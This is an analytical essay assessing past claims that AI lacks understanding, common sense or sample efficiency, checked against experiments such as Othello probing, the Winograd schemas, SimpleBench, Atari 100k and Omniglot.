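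Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear, such as to stop running and to hold up the sticks to look bigger. But this doesn't cleanly refute Bender and Koller's argument, because they exempted many systems from the start. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, from records of successful and unsuccessful conversations, or from examples that people have labelled. Companies train chatbots on pictures and on human ratings of their answers, so the argument hardly applies to the products people use in 2026. It applies to models that have only been pretrained on text. Bender and Koller stated these exemptions in the 2020 paper rather than adding them later to save the claim. Readers who took the paper as a forecast about AI in general overlooked them.

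Another test in the paper is to train a model only on Java programs and ask it what a new program outputs. Bender and Koller concede that real collections of Java code include unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input, and that a model equipped to interpret these could conceivably learn meaning from them. A further test is to train a model on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to connect them, and then ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous and patently unfair, to make the point that the training data leaves out what the task needs. A model trained that way might still fail the photograph test, but this is of little use to a forecaster, because developers who want a system to talk about pictures give it pictures with captions.

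Their treatment of translation is more troubling. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to learn from. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then offered another reading, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. On that reading, a possible refutation becomes a discovery about translation. Reinterpreting one result this way is acceptable, but if every task that a model masters is then said not to have needed understanding, the predictive claim has become the philosophical one.

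One defence is that nobody should treat the stories as tests. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, calls them "illustrative, not diagnostic". This defence works for the octopus and the bear, which help a reader see what the definition of meaning leaves out. It doesn't cover the remark about "any pure LM", because that is a prediction about real models.

Bowman accepts the core argument under some common definitions of meaning, but points out that it makes no prediction about tasks carried out entirely in text. By Bender and Koller's definition, a translation system that learned from text alone would translate without meaning, even if it had built a rich internal model of the world and used it for every sentence. The definition would classify the system the same way whether it translated well or badly. Bowman also found papers that cite the argument as if it had shown something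 about performance. One used it to motivate a new way of training language models, even though the new models would still learn from form alone, so the argument would apply equally to them.

### Looking inside a model

Experiments can test whether text prediction produces an internal model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small GPT-type network on millions of game transcripts. Each transcript was just a list of squares, and the network was given neither the board nor the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and only about 1 in 10,000 of its top choices was illegal. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from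 the training data, the network still did almost as well on those games, so it hadn't simply memorised the transcripts.

They then looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a second small network trained to read a fact from the first one's internal activity. The best probe misjudged only 1.7% of squares, while probes on an untrained copy of the network got about a quarter wrong. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the team also altered the internal activity to make one disc appear to have changed colour. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 on the same board if its activity was left unchanged. This response would not be expected from a network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which. If the probes had done no better on the trained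 network than on the untrained one, that would have been some evidence that prediction teaches only surface patterns.

It would have been weak evidence, though, because a probe can test for the right information in the wrong format. The simplest type of probe did badly at classifying each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the same network and found that simple probes worked well at classifying each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

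A model that has a board inside may not rely on it to learn something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability by examining a model's inductive bias, the kind of pattern it assumes when it generalises from a few examples. The main case was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. The team trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

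They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities found the correct law all five times, so the test could be passed. If the network had also produced Newton's law each time, that would have counted heavily against the claim that prediction gives no deeper understanding of a subject.

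Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello, with mixed results. They measured how consistently a network treats two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network pretrained on Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The pretrained network often seemed to track only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. Yet when both networks had to learn whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. So pretraining had taught the network something about the board that helped with a new task, though what it learned was incomplete.

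In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied to the orbit experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*. They attributed part of the failure to how the experiment encoded positions. It divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead and added some noise during training. A network given the past 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account of orbits, while one given only the last two encoded the force, as in Newton's, with an R² of about 0.999. The Keplerian network made better predictions, which suggests why training a network only to predict would do little to favour the Newtonian encoding.

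The reply undermines any claim that networks of this type can't represent the force. It doesn't overturn the original finding, because Liu and colleagues used a simplified set-up and measured what a probe could read, not what the network would assume when learning a new task. They also had to restrict the network to recover Newton's law from it. On this evidence, the defensible claim is that such networks won't learn the law by default from this sort of training, not that they can't learn it.

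We can't infer much from either experiment about large language models, which are trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three of them, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and a number for 10 of those moments, and asked it to fill in the remaining numbers. The numbers were forces, but they didn't tell the models this. Most of the predictions were poor. The models failed to recognise Newton's law from unlabelled numbers, which is a real weakness, but a person who understands gravity might also fail to recognise it.

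### Definitions without applications

Another approach is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a few questions are enough to test a person's grasp of a concept, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. A model that can go wrong in ways no person would may pass the keystone without understanding the concept, which the paper calls Potemkin understanding. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that didn't rhyme where it should, and then, when asked, correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

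"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the paper tested whether it could also use it.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
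| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate in the first row only, because random guessing would get half of those questions right and they wanted 1 to stand for pure guessing. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, suggests that they did this to make the numbers look bigger. The post then mistakenly halves all three rates, not just the first.

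Its other objection, that the main results include no human scores, is much stronger. The experiment supports the claim only if it shows that people who can define a concept use it correctly far more often than the models do. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as true by the definition of a keystone, and give examples of errors that they think no competent person would make. But students often memorise a definition and then can't apply it. If people who had given a correct definition also got 40% of the other tasks wrong, the models' scores would not be evidence of a non-human kind of misunderstanding. Researchers could find out by giving volunteers the same tasks.

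They also measured incoherence by having a model produce an example of a concept and later asking it whether the example fits. A score of 0 means complete consistency and 1 means guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, but the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. A weakness that one model has and another mostly lacks is a poor candidate for a barrier. But o3-mini was still inconsistent on a related test, scoring 0.66 on the same scale when it graded its own answers to questions it had made up.

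### Researchers' opinions and Hofstadter's questions

In the spring of 2022, Julian Michael, Bowman and colleagues surveyed 480 language-processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 51% agreed. The figure rose to 67% for models also trained on other data, such as images. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Many respondents, then, would not have changed their answer because a model did well on a written exam. Two respondents could have expected the same progress and still disagreed about whether a model trained only on text could understand language.

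In *The Economist* that June, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published questions that he and David Bender had asked GPT-3. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3's answer was 18 hours and 33 minutes. They also asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and its answer was October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless", since it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

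The answers were real, but the test relied on the assumption that GPT-3 would object to any nonsense it could recognise. Within days a LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, reported a rerun in which the prompt told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsensical questions. GPT-3 then gave that reply to Hofstadter's questions. By default GPT-3 continued a text in the most likely way, and in most texts a question gets a straight answer. The original result still showed that people shouldn't trust GPT-3's answers, but it was poor evidence that the model couldn't tell sense from nonsense.

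About a year later, after GPT-4 came out, Hofstadter said in an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he found it traumatic. He had always thought that computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed too far away to worry about. Now systems kept doing things he had thought were out of reach. Chatbots could change his mind because his view, unlike Searle's, had implications for what machines would do and when.

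### Keeping the philosophical claim

Many people still hold the philosophical claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several of them, including Yildirim and Paul, who argue that language models have an "instrumental" knowledge of statistical connections that is good for prediction, but lack the grounded, conceptual knowledge that people have.

There are good reasons to keep such a claim even if it leads to no forecasts. Whether a system's words are about anything bears on whether it can lie or make a promise, and perhaps on whether anyone could wrong it. A perfect performance wouldn't settle those questions, because they concern what produces the performance. The claim also matters to the study of people, because a program could match human conversation and still be a bad theory of the human mind, just as an aeroplane outflies a bird without explaining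 how birds fly. The claim may also prevent some practical mistakes. As Bender and Koller observe, listeners supply much of the meaning in a conversation, and people grew attached to ELIZA, a very simple chat program of the 1960s, although they knew what it was.

People who hold that a model could behave the same way whether or not it truly understood can't use AI's failures as support, because on their view the likelihood ratio of any result is 1. Someone who accepts Searle's argument should treat neither GPT-2's wrong sums nor GPT-3's right ones as evidence about whether the models understood.

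## Lack of common sense

People who say AI lacks common sense usually mean it as a prediction. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, places and other people that adults share and rarely write down, and a machine without it should make mistakes that no adult would. Unlike Searle's argument, this gives forecasters something to look for. But common sense is so broad that any test can cover only a small part of it, so people keep disagreeing about what passing a test shows.

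### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made up a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen, every reader picks the playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

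Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation, thought that enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already have the relevant knowledge. Nothing in the story indicates how big pens are, so a machine could process all of it and still have no reason to choose the playpen. Colleagues suggested putting the missing knowledge into the machine. That would require a universal encyclopedia, which Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is unlimited. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said that nobody had seriously proposed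 how.

This is good evidence of a limitation in the programs and proposals of 1960, but the word "imaginable" extends the claim far beyond them. Elsewhere in the same few pages, Bar-Hillel ruled out high-quality automatic translation only for "the foreseeable future". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

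Today's language models, asked to translate the story into French or German, correctly choose the word for a playpen, so the strongest version of the claim is false. Nobody had to write the encyclopedia, because networks trained to predict text learned enough about boxes and playpens from passages about other things. The weaker version was still useful. Sentences like this one defeated translation programs for decades, and for most of that time Bar-Hillel's practical advice to pair the machine with a human editor was sound.

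One famous sentence is a poor test because a model may have been trained on a discussion of it. A fair test needs many sentences of the same kind and some way to stop a program from guessing the answers by a trick.

### Trophies and suitcases

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed such a test in 2010 and called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In its best-known item, the question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase. A reader seems to need some grasp of how containers work to answer correctly.

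Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions that a pair of sentences has to meet:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each.
4. Simple facts about which words can go together don't give the answer away. A pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic breaks this rule, since pills can't be pregnant.
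5. Counts of which words appear together don't give it away either. A pair about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast, or so slow, breaks this rule, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing that the pronoun is ambiguous.

The testers use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun would answer "the suitcase" to both versions of the trophy question, so it would get one right and the other wrong. Any clue that doesn't depend on the special word has the same flaw, because the rest of the sentence is the same in both versions. A program that relies on such clues can expect to score 50%, no better than guessing, while people score about 95%.

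A sentence can still contain a link between the special word and one of the nouns. Conditions 4 and 5 are meant to prevent this, but the designers never made them precise. They had suggested using Google to check how often words occur together, but Google's results change with the user and the date. Other researchers later found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set break condition 5. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired or removed, which breaks the condition because people repair roofs far more often than trees.

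Good schemas were also hard to write. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. He thought one sentence looked promising, which said that Tom's books were full of mistakes and that some of them were "foolish" or "worthless", until he noticed that mistakes are foolish much more often than books are.

### From chance to 90%

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016, with six programs entered. It began with a qualifying round of 60 ordinary pronoun questions taken from books and other published text, and the best program got 58%. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same method got 52.8% on the actual schemas.

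| Date | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun questions at the competition | 58% |
| 2018 | The 273 standard sentences (a rule-based program, the first to beat chance on the full set) | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | The 273 standard sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | Unpublished schemas, reworded as true-or-false questions | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The 273 standard sentences | 90.1% |

The early programs ran into Bar-Hillel's problem. One of them, which used hand-written logic, solved 240 of 285 sentences when a person supplied the background knowledge and worked out the grammar. It solved 120 when it did both itself, using a search engine. Its bottleneck was obtaining the right facts.

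The systems of 2019 were pretrained language models, and nobody had supplied them with facts about suitcases. Their developers then trained them further on sentences like those in the test. For the 90.1% result, these came from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences written by people recruited and paid online. To remove accidental clues, WinoGrande's developers trained many simple classifiers on the collection and discarded the sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, which left 12,282. Kocijan and Davis's team say many of the WinoGrande sentences still fall well short of Levesque's conditions.

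The June result also matters because its test sentences came from an unreleased collection, so the model can't have got them right by remembering the published ones.

### The designers' verdict

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who built the challenge with Levesque, wrote the 2022 history with Kocijan, Marcus and another colleague. They conclude that the schemas failed as a surrogate task, because a system that solves them may still be unable to reason with common sense and need not be intelligent.

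They also print an early email, dated 5 February 2011, in which Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would produce ultra-clever brute-force techniques that beat it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Hofstadter thought Winograd's sentence was a great example but only one type among thousands, and that a prize for this type would attract engineers who liked clever tricks. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language-processing researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he got the 72.5%.

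There is a good case for calling the verdict a lesson learned rather than a moved claim. The objections came years before the success, so nobody invented them to explain it away. There is also direct evidence that the systems used shortcuts. In 131 of the 273 sentences, a tester can swap the two names, and the right answer should swap too. One example is a sentence where Bob collapses and Carl comes to help. The swap made the neural systems of the time perform worse, but not the rule-based one that had scored 57.1%. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Kocijan and colleagues summarise, changed the scoring, the training and the form of the questions to close several loopholes, and the scores of existing models dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation for it.

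However, the people who gave these warnings did not design the test. Levesque had said that a system that matched people on the schemas would have the commonsense knowledge people use to solve them. The designers write that they had expected such a system to know even more than the schemas required, and to have a way of learning more. They dropped this belief when a system did well. The same 2022 paper says that the problem of common sense remains, and cites the failings of autocorrect, speech transcription, video systems and robots, among others. Most of these are not the systems that beat the challenge, and the paper gives no score or date that would show the problem had been solved.

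One of the explanations is also somewhat circular. The 2020 review calls condition 5 the least achievable of Levesque's constraints, citing the success of statistical language models as evidence. The condition originally excluded sentences that could be solved with a simple count of words. If it now excludes anything a network can learn from text, no written question will ever meet it, and any success by a language model will be taken to show that the question was bad.

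Both descriptions fit, because the verdict makes two claims. The claim about the test is a lesson, and the evidence for it is strong. The claim that machines still lacked common sense may well have been true in 2022, but there was no longer a test for it. A replacement was available, since Charles Ortiz had already suggested in 2013 that systems be made to explain their choice of noun. The designers could have said what score on such a test, by what year, would change their minds.

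Hofstadter was right that a system could pass without settling anything about understanding, but he was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected a narrow trick, whereas most of the improvement came from pretraining on general text, which also made models better at translating and answering questions. The extra training on WinoGrande is closer to what he had in mind.

The general problem with surrogate tasks is that they assume abilities that go together in people also go together in machines. A person who can see why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase also knows that it won't fit in a smaller one, and knows many other everyday facts. A machine may have one of these abilities without the others, as happened with chess. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of common sense the more likely a system without it was to pass. Someone who in 2011 gave a pass a 5% chance if the barrier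 was real, and a 50% chance if it wasn't, had a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and should have cut the odds of a barrier to a tenth of their earlier value after the pass in 2019. Hofstadter would have put the two chances close together and hardly changed his mind. Nobody wrote down such estimates, so people could decide how much the result should count after they had seen it.

### Lists of silly mistakes

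Critics also tested common sense more informally, by giving a model short, unusual prompts and publishing the ones it got wrong. Marcus did this with GPT-2 in January 2020. When a prompt said that someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When the speaker in a prompt was from Hamburg, GPT-2 made the speaker fluent in English. Marcus concluded that the model's knowledge was superficial and unreliable despite all its data and computing power, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Later that year, he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one story, someone with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in a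 bathing suit.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried many of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and described the results in *My Bet*. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four and a half right. It no longer said that the person who drank the grape juice died. Alexander also tried a similar question each time, to check that OpenAI hadn't just patched the published ones. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader of the post gave it all 15 prompts, and it answered them all correctly. The prompts had been public for years by then, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, but it did just as well on a couple of reworded versions.

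Some of the original failures had more to do with the questions than with the model. The later GPT-3 still completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and its continuation had the speaker add that she was a proud Latina. Alexander pointed out that an American from New Jersey would be unlikely to say, in English, that they spoke fluent English. When he instead wrote that someone had grown up in Trenton and asked for their first language, the model's answer was English.

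The reruns also have the bias that Bowman found in tests built from a model's mistakes, and here it favours the optimists. A model's output is partly random, so GPT-2 might have got a few of the prompts right on a second try. Some of the rise from zero would have appeared without any improvement, though fifteen out of fifteen is far more than luck would produce.

So the lists were a bad guide to what the next models would get wrong, though Marcus's advice to invest elsewhere depended on their being a good one. The lists also did not show whether text prediction can produce common sense. Alexander acknowledges this with the example of ELIZA, which will greet you again if you say hello an hour into the conversation. A programmer could fix that without making ELIZA anywhere near intelligent. Marcus agreed that any given question was becoming easier for the models but held that critics could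 always find new ones.

### LeCun's table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, not even "GPT-5000". His reason was that this is so obvious that no text explains it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object. Models could have learned the answer from the podcast itself, but they also answer correctly about other objects on other pieces of furniture.

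This was a better barrier claim than a list of failures. It named a method, an ability and a cause, so people learned something about the cause when the claim failed. LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone writes down the rule about tables. But a network can learn the rule from thousands of passages about things like trolleys full of cups and trays that tip over, although none of them states it. Bar-Hillel had also assumed that such knowledge must be written down explicitly, in his case in an encyclopedia.

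### SimpleBench

The best-documented recent attempt to write questions that models still fail is a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations. Its maker, Philip, introduced it in 2024 in *Simple Bench* as a test on which ordinary English speakers could score over 90% while the best language models scored less than 50%, and called it an "encapsulation of the reasoning deficit" in AI. The questions are private, which makes models less likely to have trained on them. According to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

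On SimpleBench, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 17.8%, while guessing would score 16.7%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard on the SimpleBench website with 76.4%, and the human score had changed from "over 90%" to a measured 83.7%. Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% in June 2026, and a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), shows Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. These September scores contradict both the benchmark's subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", and the introduction on the SimpleBench page, which puts people ahead of every model tested and lists Claude Fable 5's 81.9% as the top score.

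However, the human average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Even if all nine were equally good, chance alone would give that average a margin of error of about five points either way, so the safe conclusion is that the best models and these nine people are level. The result also depends on the threshold, because the top score in September was below the original 90%. A claim that models will stay below people needs a careful measurement of people before anyone tests the models.

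### How long the failures lasted

Bar-Hillel's sentence lasted roughly six decades as an example of what machines could not do. The Winograd schemas lasted about nine years after Levesque proposed them, but models went from the first above-chance score on the full set to 90% in less than two years. Models solved most of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts within two and a half years and all of them within a little over three. LeCun's example lasted about a year, and the human lead on SimpleBench about two. The same pattern appears outside common sense. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now saturate within months tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute this partly to better models and partly to test questions that probably got into the training data.

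From about 2020 on, a forecaster who read that the best model had failed a simple written question could reasonably expect the failure to last two or three years at most. That estimate comes from a handful of famous cases that somebody went back to check. It is much less useful for judging the broad claim that models lack common sense, because a fixed list of questions can't show whether a critic could write another one that current models fail. Testing that claim requires repeatedly drawing new everyday questions and measuring how often the current models get them wrong.

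Google DeepMind published something close to this in November 2026, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with the sort of silly mistakes that people share on social media, wrote new questions of the same kinds, and kept those that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four tries. The final set has 544 questions, in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

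These numbers support a narrower complaint than the one Marcus made in 2020. The best models solved every family at least once, so they can solve them but don't do so reliably, which is a serious fault in a system that has to work unsupervised. The remaining mistakes are also of a different kind, since 73% of the wrong answers across the models tested came from visual perception, in tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these tasks than with text.

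## Sample inefficiency

Critics of neural networks have long said that machines learn too slowly to become generally intelligent. A person picks up a video game in an afternoon, while a network may need weeks of play. The technical term is sample efficiency, which means how much performance a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. Unlike the claims about understanding and common sense, this one came with numbers from the start, but people never agreed on the unit. They have counted:

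- examples, such as the drawings of a letter that a learner sees before it can recognise the letter
- hours of play
- words heard or read
- operations, the steps of arithmetic that a computer carries out, or a rough equivalent for a brain

Anyone comparing the sample efficiency of people and machines also has to decide where to start counting. A language model starts a new game after pretraining on much of the web, while a ten-year-old starts it after ten years of life, with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Depending on these choices, the same comparison can make the person look thousands of times more efficient than the machine, or less efficient.

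### Frostbite

The best-known version of the claim is stated in hours. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) examines the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned 49 Atari games by trial and error from the screen and the score. DQN reached human level or better on 29 of them. One of its worst games was Frostbite, where the player hops between drifting ice floes to build an igloo and has to plan several jumps ahead.

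A professional gamer practised each game for about two hours. DQN played each one for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long, and still got less than 10% of the professional's score on Frostbite. Two improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but slowly. The first was below 3.5% after two hours and at 46% after 231 hours. Random play gets about 1.5%. Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then beat the professional's average within 20 minutes.

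Lake and colleagues argued that machines that learn as people do would have to go beyond the engineering trends of the time, for example by building causal models of the world and making new concepts out of old parts. They didn't say that neural networks would never catch up, and they expected future networks to look very different. Their claim is hard to refute because it is about a method and gives no date or score.

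One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human has years of relevant experience and DQN starts from nothing. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" agrees, and replies that this was the point, since "People never start completely from scratch". That is a good answer, but if prior experience is a fair advantage for people, it is also fair for machines. This mattered little in 2016, but it makes a model that has read the web a legitimate competitor.

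They also listed other goals that a person could adopt immediately, such as getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or dying as quickly as possible. A network trained only to maximise the score would need retraining for each. Most later researchers kept the time limit but dropped this part of the challenge.

### Two hours of Atari

Researchers turned the complaint into a benchmark called Atari 100k. A program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, about two hours of play, and the human players get two hours to practise as well. The score for each game is

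(program − random play) / (human − random play),

so 0% means no better than random and 100% means level with the human. Programs without such a limit were using more and more experience. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts the 100 billion frames that one of them used into 52.7 years of continuous play.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a program called EfficientZero beat the human average within the two hours. Its mean score was 194% of the human's and its median was 109%, and it outscored the human in 14 of the 26 games. It started from scratch, without the prior knowledge that was supposed to explain why humans learn so fast. EfficientZero learns a model of how the game responds to its actions, then uses it to search through possible futures before each move. The biggest improvement came from training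 it to predict its own internal description of the next screen, which gives it much more to learn from than the occasional point scored. Without this training, the median fell to 34%.

EfficientZero's results varied widely between games, though. It scored 14 times the human level in Breakout, and that game alone contributes more than a quarter of the total used to calculate the mean. In Frostbite it got 296 points against the human's 4,335, which is 5% on the benchmark's scale. An older and generally weaker method had scored 41%. So someone who bet in 2016 that no program would match people across a range of Atari games after two hours of play would have lost within five years, but EfficientZero would not have refuted the same claim about Frostbite alone.

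Later programs are uneven in the same way. The six that *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares have means between 125% and 157% but medians between 37% and 71%, so each of them scored below the human in at least half the games. Most such programs also train separately for each game, but *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% for a single model that plays them all.

### One drawing of a letter

The other challenge from Lake's group concerns how many examples a learner needs. People who see one drawing of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet can pick out a second drawing of it from among 20 characters of that alphabet, with an error rate of at most 4.5%. The test uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and a program may study 30 of the alphabets beforehand. In 2015 a simple neural network got 13.5% wrong, while Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a program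 that treats each character as a sequence of pen strokes, got 3.3% wrong. A machine had therefore matched people before the argument began, and the barrier claim covered only networks without that sort of built-in structure.

Three years later the field seemed to have solved the problem, but Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) found in *The Omniglot challenge* that most researchers had adopted an easier version of it. This version mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same one, and added rotated copies of each character, which gave the networks four times as many to study. Lake and his colleagues reran one of the best methods, the prototypical network, on several versions of the problem.

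| Task | Characters studied beforehand | Error, prototypical network | Error, BPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different alphabets, with rotated copies | 4,800 | 4.0% | not tested |
| Same alphabet, with rotated copies | 3,856 | 6.0% | not tested |
| Same alphabet (the original test) | 964 | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| Same alphabet, only five alphabets studied | 146 | about 30% | about 4% |

In every row, the network needed one example of each new character, but the amount of data it needed to be trained on first differed. The phrase "learning from one example" leaves out that earlier training.

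Another network reduced the error on the same-alphabet task to 1.5%, better than people, by training on rotated and distorted copies of existing drawings. Whether this result counts depends again on the unit, because nobody had to collect new drawings, but the network trained on far more characters than most people ever study.

Opinions then differed on whether Omniglot was solved. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a harder replacement because recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), Omniglot's creators still considered it unsolved, since networks had not reached human level on the same-alphabet task without heavy use of altered copies of the training images. The creators had kept to their original claim, and the people who called the problem solved had changed the test. The original challenge required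 a single model to do five things, including drawing new examples and inventing new characters, and the five-alphabet version was part of the first release. By 2019 no new program had attempted all five tasks.

### A child's worth of words

Language models seem far less sample-efficient than children. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 20 to 70 million by the age of ten. Language models typically train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One trillion is about 14,000 times the higher figure for the child. But the two end up with different abilities, since the model can discuss tax law in several languages and the ten-year-old can't. A useful comparison has to hold either the data or the ability fixed.

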